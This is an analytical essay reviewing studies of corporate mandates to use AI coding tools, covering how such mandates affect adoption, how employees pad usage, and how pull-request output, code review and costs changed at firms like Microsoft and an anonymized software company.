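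These correlations don't establish cause, so they can't rule out a larger effect. Padding may have done more damage than the minutes suggest, because most of it happened in the last days of the month, when it could have taken time from sales work. The researchers mention this possibility but couldn't separate it from other possible explanations. It is fairly safe to conclude that sales didn't suffer when measured AI use fell by 30%, but a company should not expect to gain 7% by halving its own quota.

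### What carries over to programmers

A quota is less useful for developers than it was for MedTech's staff. Its main benefit at MedTech was getting people to try the assistant, but most developers already use AI tools at work. A quota could still introduce some of them to coding agents, which are newer. If most engineers at a company already run agents every week, though, a quota would bring in few new users, and people would still pad their usage to meet it.

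Padding is also easier with an agent. MedTech's employees had to enter each wasted query themselves, but a developer can give an agent one pointless task and leave it using tokens all afternoon. The best defense that Gong and colleagues suggest is to monitor the content of AI use as well as the amount. That would catch the air-fryer questions. But if the company then judged people on content, Goodhart's law would apply again, and employees could pad with plausible questions about work. It is even harder to tell from a log whether an agent's abandoned prototype was padding or an honest experiment.

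A randomized trial would give better evidence about engineers. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, listed in a registry of social science studies, randomly assigns whole engineering teams to one of three incentive schemes. Random assignment addresses the concern that the branches that switched early differed from the others. After three months, participants also report how likely they are to keep using the tool once the trial ends, which gives some evidence of whether adoption under an incentive lasts.

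The MedTech results apply least well to targets for the share of code written by AI. Padding at MedTech wasted time but didn't replace human work. Under a rule like the one in Liu Ming's department, gaming the target does replace human work, and the resulting code can end up in the product. Employees can game targets for merged pull requests in other ways, such as splitting one change into several, which He and colleagues checked for at the company they studied.

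## Why executives order adoption, and what makes developers adopt

Executives give several reasons for AI mandates, and critics suspect other, unstated ones. Only some of these reasons depend on the tools being useful. An executive who thinks developers are slow to learn a good tool can stop pushing once they have learned it, but one who wants impressive figures for investors has no obvious reason to stop.

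### Slow uptake and skills that take practice

Armstrong's stated reason for mandating AI tools at Coinbase was impatience, after he heard that adoption could take months. Developers in general may not have been slow, though. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) calls their uptake "rapid" and cites Stack Overflow's 2023 survey for the claim that 56% of professional developers used GitHub Copilot. But only 44% of developers in that survey used any AI tool, so the 56% is almost certainly a share of those who did. On that reading, about a quarter of developers used Copilot two years before the best-known mandates, which is quick uptake for a new product but still a minority of developers.

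Developers who have an AI tool often don't use it. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization through most of 2025. It excluded anyone who never used Copilot during that time, yet the remaining engineers didn't use it in about a third of their working weeks. Gong and colleagues suggest that workers may prefer their routines, dislike spending time on learning, or fear that showing what AI can do will endanger their jobs. An order to use AI can overcome habit, but it probably increases the fear of job loss.

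Interviews partly support Lütke's argument that people learn to use AI only by using it a lot. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with developers who worked on the same teams but used Copilot very differently. One asked an agent to make a similar change in about 15 files, got some errors and went back to doing it by hand. A teammate also started badly, typing a few words as if into Google, but learned to tell the tool "a short story" about the goal and what had already failed.

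### Competitors, investors and products to sell

Some mandates come from fear of falling behind. In UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025), Kathi Enderes of the HR research firm The Josh Bersin Company calls AI transformation "table stakes for competitive survival". An executive can believe this without knowing what the tools are good for. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies spending heavily on AI for their staff haven't figured out what to do next. This is more consistent with executives reacting to competitors than with them responding to how their own engineers work.

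Executives may also order adoption with investors in mind. By May 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on track for about $700 billion of capital spending that year, and Roytburg reports that such companies tell investors their AI chips are busy as soon as they are installed. Employees who run agents all day would help make that true. But Gil Luria, the analyst who criticized Amazon's leaderboard, didn't think these companies supplied more of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue than one would expect of firms with so many programmers. Companies seem more likely to impress investors with announcements about AI-written code than with token bills, though there is no direct evidence that anyone issued a mandate for this purpose.

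The commercial interest of the companies that sell AI is easier to document. According to Roytburg, nearly half of the profits in Amazon's latest results that May came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers Anthropic's Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI, two command-line agents that developers instruct by typing in a text terminal. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) report in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that soon after the end of April, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code within about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The reason may have been cost, but the change also favored Microsoft's own product.

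Commercial interest can't explain AI mandates in general. Shopify and Coinbase don't rely on coding tools for their income, and MedTech built its assistant for its own staff, yet all three ordered people to use AI. The Meta engineer's theory about training data remains speculation.

### How command-line agents spread at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and her or his colleagues' study is the best evidence on what gets developers to try a tool.

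The study covers tens of thousands of engineers between 5 January and 29 April 2026. To study who adopts, Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked only at Copilot CLI and excluded engineers with access to Claude Code, who already had an agent. For each week, they estimated how the odds that an engineer would open Copilot CLI for the first time varied with colleagues' use of it over the previous 14 days. They also checked who kept using it, which they defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

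| Who was already using Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| At least a quarter of the engineer's code-review partners | +54% | Similar rise |
| The engineer's direct manager | +82% | +22% |

Each figure is relative to an engineer with no such colleagues using the tool. Suppose this engineer has a 2% chance of trying it in a given week. The chance would be about 3.6% if the direct manager used it, and about 6% if many people under the same senior manager did.

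The model compares engineers in the same week and the same broad division, so a company-wide event or a division's campaign can't explain these differences. It also accounts for seniority, tenure, earlier coding activity and earlier use of Copilot in an editor. But similar engineers tend to work together, and a whole group may adopt a tool at once because it suits their work. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a manager's use may come with "implicit or explicit directives".

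The strongest predictor, use among people under the same senior manager, has the same weakness. These people see each other's work, but they also receive that manager's emails, so the effect of a single instruction would look much like engineers learning from one another. Use by review partners is a somewhat better test of peer influence because it predicted adoption even after the model accounted for the direct manager and the wider group, but the association is much weaker.

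Whether engineers kept using the tool depended more on their work. Those who had opened at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of keeping it than those who had opened none. Engineers who had already used Copilot in an editor were more likely to try the command-line version but had 12 to 15% lower odds of keeping it, perhaps because they could go back to the editor they were used to. Rank and years at the company mattered little.

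### What adopters gained

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either agent to predict how many pull requests this group would have merged without one. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and found a difference of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance.

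These developers picked up a new agent in its first week of wide use, so most were probably keen on it. Their 24% gain doesn't predict what a reluctant colleague would gain if ordered to use the agent. The researchers also point out that merged pull requests don't measure whether the software got better.

Heilman and colleagues compared each engineer across different weeks, rather than comparing keen engineers with reluctant ones. They counted interactions with Copilot, such as prompts and accepted suggestions, and adjusted for time spent coding and browsing.

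| Copilot interactions in the week | Completed pull requests, compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

The curve is nearly flat above 42 interactions. If it reflects cause and effect, pushing moderate users to become heavy users would achieve almost nothing, which weakens the case for leaderboards.

Several checks support the result. Using Copilot in Word or Teams wasn't associated with more pull requests in the same way, so the gain doesn't just reflect weeks when engineers were more enthusiastic about AI. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted teammates' output, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the cause. The gain was greatest, at 70%, for pull requests touching seven or more files, so engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

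Heilman and colleagues can't rule out that engineers turn to Copilot in weeks when their tasks suit it. This matters for mandates because an order adds use in the weeks when an engineer would have judged the tool unhelpful. Liuson emailed managers during the study, but the model removes any change common to all engineers in a given week, so the results don't show whether her email raised use.

### Expectations without time to learn

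The interviews by Miller and colleagues come closer to showing how developers respond to pressure. The researchers found 27 pairs of developers at a large software company, each with one frequent and one infrequent Copilot user. Both members of a pair had the same manager, job title, level, country and main programming language. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the frequent users used Copilot on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on 5.5. The interviewer talked to the infrequent user first, then asked the teammate how they had handled the same obstacles.

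Both members of a pair heard much the same messages from management, so those messages alone can't explain a sixfold difference in use. But the researchers chose pairs with large gaps, so the interviews don't show how common such gaps are. Frequent users tended to treat the tool as a colleague and adjust their requests when it failed, while infrequent users more often saw it as a feature that either worked or didn't.

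Many developers in both groups described what Miller and colleagues call the "productivity pressure paradox". Managers assume that access to AI makes people faster, so they expect more work and set tighter deadlines. Developers then have no time to learn the tool and fall back on the methods they know, so the expected gain doesn't happen. One developer called it a "chicken or egg problem" because getting better at writing prompts might save time, but it was unclear how much time that would take first.

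In these accounts, pressure to produce more kept people writing code by hand, the opposite of what one would expect if pressure took people out of software work. But the tools of spring 2025 needed more guidance than today's. A developer with a tight deadline in late 2026 can give an agent the whole task, so the same pressure may now lead developers to write less code by hand.

Encouragement from leaders persuaded one developer who had stalled to try again, but another was tired of hearing "use AI, use AI" with little practical help. A colleague's demonstration was better received. On one team, someone shared their screen and used an agent to build a user-interface component, a task the team did often, and both members of the pair discussed it. Some developers also had three to five days a semester for learning.

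The interviews covered volunteers at one company that promoted AI heavily, and they can't establish cause. Usage figures came only from Copilot, so a developer who preferred an unapproved tool such as Cursor would have counted as an infrequent user. Official logs miss unapproved use, even though it is a good sign that a tool is useful, since nobody ordered it.

### Microsoft's account of its own rollout

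*Powering the new age of AI-led engineering in IT at Microsoft* (Microsoft, March 2026) explains how Microsoft Digital, the company's internal IT organization, encouraged its engineers to adopt AI. Its leaders concluded early on that top-down mandates "wouldn't work" and would only deepen skepticism. They set no quotas and encouraged engineers to try AI on low-risk jobs such as summarizing documentation. According to Microsoft, AI won people over by getting rid of drudgery. Beth Garrison, a network engineer there, believes engineers will "flock to use AI" if it does that.

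Nine months earlier, Liuson had told managers elsewhere in Microsoft that using AI was "no longer optional". Different divisions can have different policies, but the "no quotas" period was only the first phase at Microsoft Digital. Its leaders later set out to change the view of AI as "optional or experimental", and the account describes AI moving "from curiosity to expectation". A stated expectation is already a mild mandate. The article also has a commercial purpose, since it invites large customers to book a talk with Microsoft's experts, and a story about engineers who came to accept AI on their own is good advertising.

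### Resentment and pretended use

Evidence from a law firm suggests that the reason managers give for using AI affects how much employees use it. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes research by Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues, who interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. People required to use AI often felt their work had lost its meaning. The researchers then followed two similar divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. One manager presented an AI tool as a way to draft documents faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for, and paralegals in that division used the tool 58% more.

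The second manager also provided training, weekly lunches for swapping tips and time to experiment, so the 58% can't be attributed to the sales pitch alone. Two divisions are also a very small sample, but the result fits what developers told Miller and colleagues about time to learn.

Karunakaran is also the main critic in the Washington Post's November 2026 report on why mandates can backfire. Slashdot quotes the report as saying his research found that a mandate may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to "mindlessly check the box". The report also cites a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, in which more than half of employees said they had less say than they wanted over new technology at work. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports that even Anthropic,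 which sells AI to employers, says leaders who push it can make workers feel watched.

A 2026 survey by the software vendor WalkMe found that employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI, though the company's chief executive suspects they are now overconfident (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*).

Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, and that some feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down.

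Employees may also have reasons to hide their AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. The effect appeared even where employers encourage AI, so workers who follow company policy may lose the trust of the manager who enforces it. The experiments covered only reports, and supervisors may judge code differently.

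Software engineers seem less hostile to AI than many office workers. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. In those reviews, people in leadership roles wrote about AI most favorably, but engineers were also more positive than negative. Although people who post reviews aren't a random sample, surveys of workers in general probably exaggerate how much developers resent the tools.

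The benefits are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all the hours saved. Under a uniform quota, workers who save no time have to use AI as much as those who save a day a week.

Some people take on more work with AI than anyone demands. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied a 200-person technology company for eight months. According to beSpacific's *The AI Law Professor*, its employees, without being asked, worked faster, took on broader responsibilities and let work run into evenings and weekends. Even without an order, a colleague's faster pace can put pressure on others.

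### A manager's example

When a manager fixes a bug with an agent during a team meeting, one engineer may learn a technique while another concludes that her next review should mention AI. Most people in the room probably do some of both. Microsoft's records show that a manager used Copilot CLI, but not how the team interpreted it. A manager's use was associated with a much larger increase in trying the tool than in continuing to use it. This could mean that people obeyed and then stopped, or that they were curious and then disappointed.

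Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their data before Microsoft withdrew Claude Code, because engineers moved to Copilot CLI by policy would have looked like voluntary adopters. They could choose that cutoff because the company announced the change. If a team leader just remarks that everyone should be using the agent by Friday, researchers have no announced date to use as a cutoff.

The effects of orders and usefulness are easier to separate once people have started using a tool. The same engineer completes more pull requests in the weeks when they use Copilot more, even though the expectation to use it applies every week, and one teammate uses it six times as often as another under the same manager. Usefulness, or at least each person's experience of it, has to account for part of both differences. The evidence on why people start is much more mixed. First use jumped after MedTech's quota,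 but the change around the date of the order at He and colleagues' company was small. A cleaner test would randomly assign some managers to demonstrate an agent without asking anyone to use it, and others to ask for its use without a demonstration.

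## One company's order to double output

Few AI mandates are specific enough to test, but He and colleagues studied one that was. In June 2025, a company ordered its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. It also kept records of what each developer did before and after the order. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but output hardly changed when the order went out. Output rose only as individual developers took up AI tools and kept using them, and over the same period people reviewed a shrinking share of the code.

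### The company and its records

The company sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. It gave the researchers its records on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis. He et al. published the results in July 2026 and later revised them.

The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They start 17 months before the order, when most of these developers had not yet used AI. The main analysis keeps the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, since one or two months of activity can't show a change. According to the tool logs, 451 used Cursor or Claude Code at some point and 113 never did. Some of the 113 may have left before the order was given in June 2025, so not all of them necessarily defied it.

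He and colleagues chose a company where conditions favored AI. It encouraged experiments, had many new repositories, and paid for tools without limits, so they treat its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The study also can't show how much the free tokens, the training or the wording of the order mattered, because every developer at the one company studied had the same ones.

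### Comparing developers with their own past

Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have greatly overstated the tools' effect on productivity, because early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they started using the tools.

The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for other changes over the same months, they used colleagues whose AI use didn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer opens 40 PRs a month before she starts using Claude Code and 55 afterward, while a colleague who doesn't use AI goes from 10 to 11. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.375 and his by 1.10. Dividing her growth factor by his gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase. The fourfold difference in their starting output doesn't affect the estimate.

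This is difference-in-differences again, in a version that economists call staggered because people start at different times. Some developers took up Cursor well before the order, while most began with Claude Code after it. The baseline regression is:

log(PRsᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ × Postₜ + εᵢₜ

PRsᵢₜ is the number of PRs that developer i opened in month t. αᵢ is a constant for each developer that accounts for lasting differences between them, such as seniority or speed. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the logs record the developer using AI and 0 otherwise. Postₜ is 1 in every month after the order, and εᵢₜ is the variation left unexplained. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient b means output is multiplied by eᵇ, so 0.35 means about 42% more PRs.

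The researchers can estimate β₁, the effect of adopting AI, because developers adopted it in different months. In most months, they can compare developers who had just started with those who had not. The order reached everyone at once, so β₂ also includes anything else that raised everyone's output that summer, such as a reorganization or a rush of customer requests. One important change was the company's rollout of Claude Code, a new coding agent, around the date of the order.

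A stricter version of the regression replaces Postₜ with a separate constant for each calendar month. These constants absorb everything that affected all developers in a given month, such as a holiday, a new AI model or the order itself. He and colleagues prefer this version, although it cannot estimate the order's effect.

Both versions assume that, without AI, adopters' output would have moved in step with everyone else's. Output was flat in the months before people adopted, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. The tools weren't assigned at random, so a developer who started using AI and working harder in the same month, perhaps to impress her manager, would look the same in the data as one whom AI had made faster.

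### How output doubled

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 PRs a month in January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout the study increased their output by a factor of 2.3, so new staff don't explain the rise. The order's metric, which counts merged PRs and includes engineers who opened none that month, rose by a factor of 2.31.

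Very little of the increase in output came with the order itself. In the baseline regression, output was about 10% higher after June 2025 for reasons other than a developer's own recorded use of AI. Even this 10% increase may reflect AI use that the tool logs missed. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the logs, 36 had opened at least one PR that the company labeled as AI-written. When the researchers used these labels as well as the logs to identify adopters, the 10% increase fell to almost zero.

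The larger gain began when each developer started using AI, and most of it came gradually. In the stricter version, first use raised output by about 12%, and output kept rising as the developer accumulated AI-written code. The study's main estimate combines both effects at the amount of use developers had built up by April 2026, and is 1.46 times the earlier output. The baseline version gives 1.72. When the researchers tracked developers by time since adoption, adjusting for the order but not for each month, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine.

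The growth after first use is harder to interpret than the initial jump because high output may cause heavy AI use as well as result from it. A developer who produces more code also accumulates more AI-written code. He and colleagues measured accumulated use only up to the previous month to limit this problem, but they still call the relationship an association.

The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method. The table shows each method's estimate of the effect of adoption as a single average change, which combines people's first months with AI and their later ones.

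| Method | Average effect of adoption on monthly PRs |
|---|---|
| Baseline regression, without the developers who never adopted | +45% |
| Baseline regression | +42% |
| Separate constant for each month | +22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +18%, not statistically significant |
| Borusyak imputation | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The last two methods compare each adopter only with developers who hadn't yet adopted. The baseline can use someone who adopted in July as a comparison for someone who adopted in January, even though the July adopter's output is still climbing because of AI. The newer methods avoid this mistake, but they may miss some of AI's effect. Output rose steeply among both users and non-users in early 2026, and these methods attribute all of that shared rise to the time period rather than to AI.

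He and his colleagues think this understates an effect that grows with use. They may be right, especially since some of the supposed non-users had AI-labeled PRs. But if people without AI also produced more, it would be reasonable to argue that something besides AI raised output. All five estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Even with the main estimate of 1.46, output has to rise by about a further 43% to reach 2.09, for reasons common to everyone. The order may have contributed, along with better AI models and faster approvals, but the data can't separate their effects.

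Engineers who had the target but not the tools seem to have produced little more in the months after the order. This counts against the simplest version of the pressure explanation, in which engineers hurry because an executive demands more. The order may still have led people to start using the tools, since most adoption came in a wave after it. The records don't show how many would have started using Claude Code that summer anyway, just because the company had begun paying for it.

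### Where the gain was larger, and what it cost

AI raised output much more in new code than in old. In repositories created since 2022, adoption was associated with 44% more PRs. In older ones the increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison covers the same developers' work in both kinds of repository, and the difference between the two effects is statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The target applied equally to both, so pressure is a poor explanation for the difference. The difference looks more like the pattern at Coinbase, where AI helped some kinds of work and did little for others.

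Seniority made less difference. Adoption raised output by 27% among engineers in the most junior tier, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among staff engineers, the next level up, but these figures aren't significantly different. Managers were the exception. Their output rose by 86%, though from a low base, since many had been shipping little code before. AI seems to have brought managers back to writing software, or at least to directing an agent that writes it.

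The company's AI use was expensive by the standards of software tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. PRs per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so spending per PR rose more than tenfold, to around $19. The company spent an extra $814 a month per developer and got roughly 18 more PRs from each, or about $45 per additional PR. That amount is still cheap next to an engineer's time, but it excludes spending on Cursor and the time people spent reviewing the extra PRs.

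Developers were gaining practice over these months while the AI models were also improving. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output after three releases of Anthropic's models, but the estimates were implausible. Two releases appeared to lower output, and the third, Opus 4.6, appeared to raise it by 85%. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on August 2025, which they treated as a month without a release, and found an apparent effect as large as some of the others. Anthropic did release Opus 4.1 that month, but a new model is unlikely to have caused the apparent effect, which was a fall in output of about 21%. He and colleagues concluded that company-wide records aren't enough to separate the effect of better models from that of the general rise in use.

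Evidence from outside the company favors better models over practice as the main cause of the gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, including a group who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. This group's gains declined and leveled off through the summer and fall of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in late November. If practice were the main cause, the gains should have climbed steadily.

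If practice produces the gain, as Lütke argued, a company has a reason to push people to start early, but if better models produce it, a developer who waits until the tools improve may lose very little. The GitHub evidence comes from self-selected early enthusiasts, who perhaps had less to learn than most of the company's staff.

### Whether developers gamed the target

By Goodhart's law, setting a target for merged pull requests should make the count a less reliable measure of the work done. An engineer could split one change into three, or have an agent do it. The researchers tested for gaming in four ways, and each time found more evidence of real work than of padding.

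They first looked at timing. Engineers can split a change without AI, so if they had set out to game the target, the count should have jumped soon after June 2025 among both AI users and non-users, but it barely moved. This is good evidence that engineers didn't start gaming the target immediately, but it is weaker evidence that they didn't do so later. The order allowed twelve months, and output rose most steeply in early 2026, as the deadline approached. At MedTech, employees left much of their quota until the last days of the month. Engineers also had better AI models by early 2026, so the steep rise isn't necessarily due to gaming.

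The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. If people had been splitting their work, PRs should have become smaller. The number of files in each PR hardly changed, which may mean that AI wrote longer code to do the same job. The result is less clear in the stricter version of the analysis, where adoption raised the number of PRs by about 15% but total changed lines by only about 6%, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some splitting at the moment of adoption therefore remains possible, though the average PR didn't shrink in that version either.

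A developer with too few PRs could also open easy ones, such as routine updates to the outside software that a product relies on. The researchers checked for this by using titles and branch names to classify PRs. At April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 2.1 times as many PRs for new features, compared with 1.8 times as many PRs overall. Maintenance PRs, which include the routine updates, grew by a factor of 1.9, so they did not drive the increase.

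This sorting depends on PR titles, and a third of them fit no category. AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so some of the growth in features and fixes may come from clearer labels. The increase in bug fixes could also mean that there were more bugs to fix. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

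Finally, people might have met the target by working longer, which would change what the doubling means even though it isn't gaming. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and activity outside a developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain, but that limit doesn't cover longer hours within a day. After adopting AI, developers had about 40 more minutes between their first and last recorded actions each day. Some of that increase appears only because opening more PRs leaves more timestamps, but some may be longer work.

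Together, the four tests make large-scale padding unlikely, but they don't establish that the extra code was worth having. A developer would pass all four by spending normal working hours on large, clearly titled features that no customer wanted.

### Three times the volume, half again as many reviewers

The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many PRs in April 2026 as in early 2025, because PRs per developer doubled and more developers were opening them. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of PRs per reviewer doubled.

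The share of PRs that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive review fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half.

Reviewers did more, even though these percentages suggest they did less. The table gives approximate numbers, calculated by applying the shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 PRs in early 2025.

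| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |

People commented on roughly two thirds more PRs than before, but the number that someone approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had limited attention for detailed review, so they approved the extra PRs quickly or didn't review them at all.

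Waiting times fit this account. The threshold for the slowest tenth of PRs rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours from first saved edit to finish. It fell in early 2026, which on a dashboard would look like a solved problem. But among PRs that got a substantive review, the threshold rose from about 63 hours before the increase to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. PRs finished faster overall because fewer of them went through the slower process of substantive review.

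Part of this was a decision by management. Late in the study, the company began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval, which let some of them skip human review. The order didn't require this, but it set a target for merged PRs and none for review, so waiting for a careful review made the target harder to meet, and the review itself didn't count toward it. The company also needed an AI reviewer good enough to trust. Both pressure and better tools probably played a part, and no result in the study separates their effects.

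When people did review AI-written code, they didn't approve it without scrutiny. He et al. compared PRs with and without an AI label by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order, the AI-labeled PRs drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were just as likely to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. Perhaps reviewers needed more time to understand code that the person submitting it hadn't written. The labeled PRs may also have involved harder tasks, in which case AI didn't cause the delay.

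Less thorough review is not always due to AI adoption. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, which suggests a broader trend. The company study by He and colleagues had no second company for comparison and only describes the changes in review. Still, a general trend is unlikely to explain the company's tripling of volume and deliberate switch to automatic approval.

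Larger studies also find pressure on review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more changes needed revision. He and colleagues did not see a similar rise in revisions at the company they studied, where rounds of review stayed flat. Automated review may not relieve human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of PRs.

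### Reverts stayed flat

The share of PRs that reverted earlier changes didn't rise, and if anything fell slightly. One would expect it to rise if worse code had been getting through. But because the total number of PRs tripled, people still had many more reverts to handle than before. The share of PRs that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reviewers may have become a little stricter, or developers may have opened more PRs that they later abandoned.

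The researchers also checked how often developers had to repair their own recent work. In the week after an AI-labeled PR was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other PRs. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so these developers were busier in general. After the researchers adjusted for that, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. However, the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier PR, and the test misses fixes made by somebody else.

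None of these measures would detect a service outage, an undiscovered security hole, or working code that no one at the company can safely change. They also become less reliable as code review declines, because fewer people read the code closely enough to notice faults. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they could not have detected a gradual decline with these records.

### From code to releases and users

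The data didn't include the company's release records, so the study can't show whether customers got twice as much. Demirer and colleagues followed work on GitHub further, from lines of code to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. This avoids relying on developers who appear not to use AI today, many of whom may be using it undetected.

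Matching can't remove every bias, since people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other, the packaging tool Docker, was associated with a rise of about 23% in commits, much less than they found for coding agents.

The table shows the increase at each stage of the work, about five to seven months after adoption. "Supervised" agents work alongside the developer, while "autonomous" agents work on a task independently and submit a pull request. The last column is the sum of the other three.

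| Stage | Autocompletion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| PRs opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The headline figures, 180% for coding activity and 30% for releases, do not come from following one group of developers as they adopted each kind of tool. The autocompletion results are from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, while the results for agents are from 2025. The evidence on releases also comes from fewer developers than the rest, because most publish no releases in a typical quarter and dropped out of that part of the analysis. Even so, the gain is much smaller for releases than for coding activity,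 with both autocompletion and supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to build. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, while a value above one would mean that plenty of code could largely make up for a shortage of people. If the output of one stage rises by a factor G and human effort stays the same, the next stage rises by:

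(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

When G is 2, this gives 1.43, so doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's by 43% and the one after that by 25%. Even if AI produced unlimited code at no cost, the next stage's output could rise by only 59%, because the same number of people would be handling the code.

In the model, PRs are two stages before releases, so doubling PRs would raise releases by about a quarter if the same numbers held at He and colleagues' company. This estimate is only illustrative, because Demirer and colleagues fitted the two parameters to autocompletion alone, on public code, and they call the exercise suggestive. Agents do better than the formula predicts at several stages, since they can organize changes and open PRs as well as write code. The company also didn't hold human effort fixed, because it let PRs through without a human reviewer. That gets around the limit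 if the reviewer wasn't needed, but otherwise it causes problems later.

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests companies put more resources into the later stages of the process, which are merging, releasing and maintaining software, by retraining staff or hiring.

More software is reaching the public, but people don't seem to be using more of it. Developers added about 100,000 new apps to Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Yet across the app stores for iPhones, Android phones and the Chrome browser, total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

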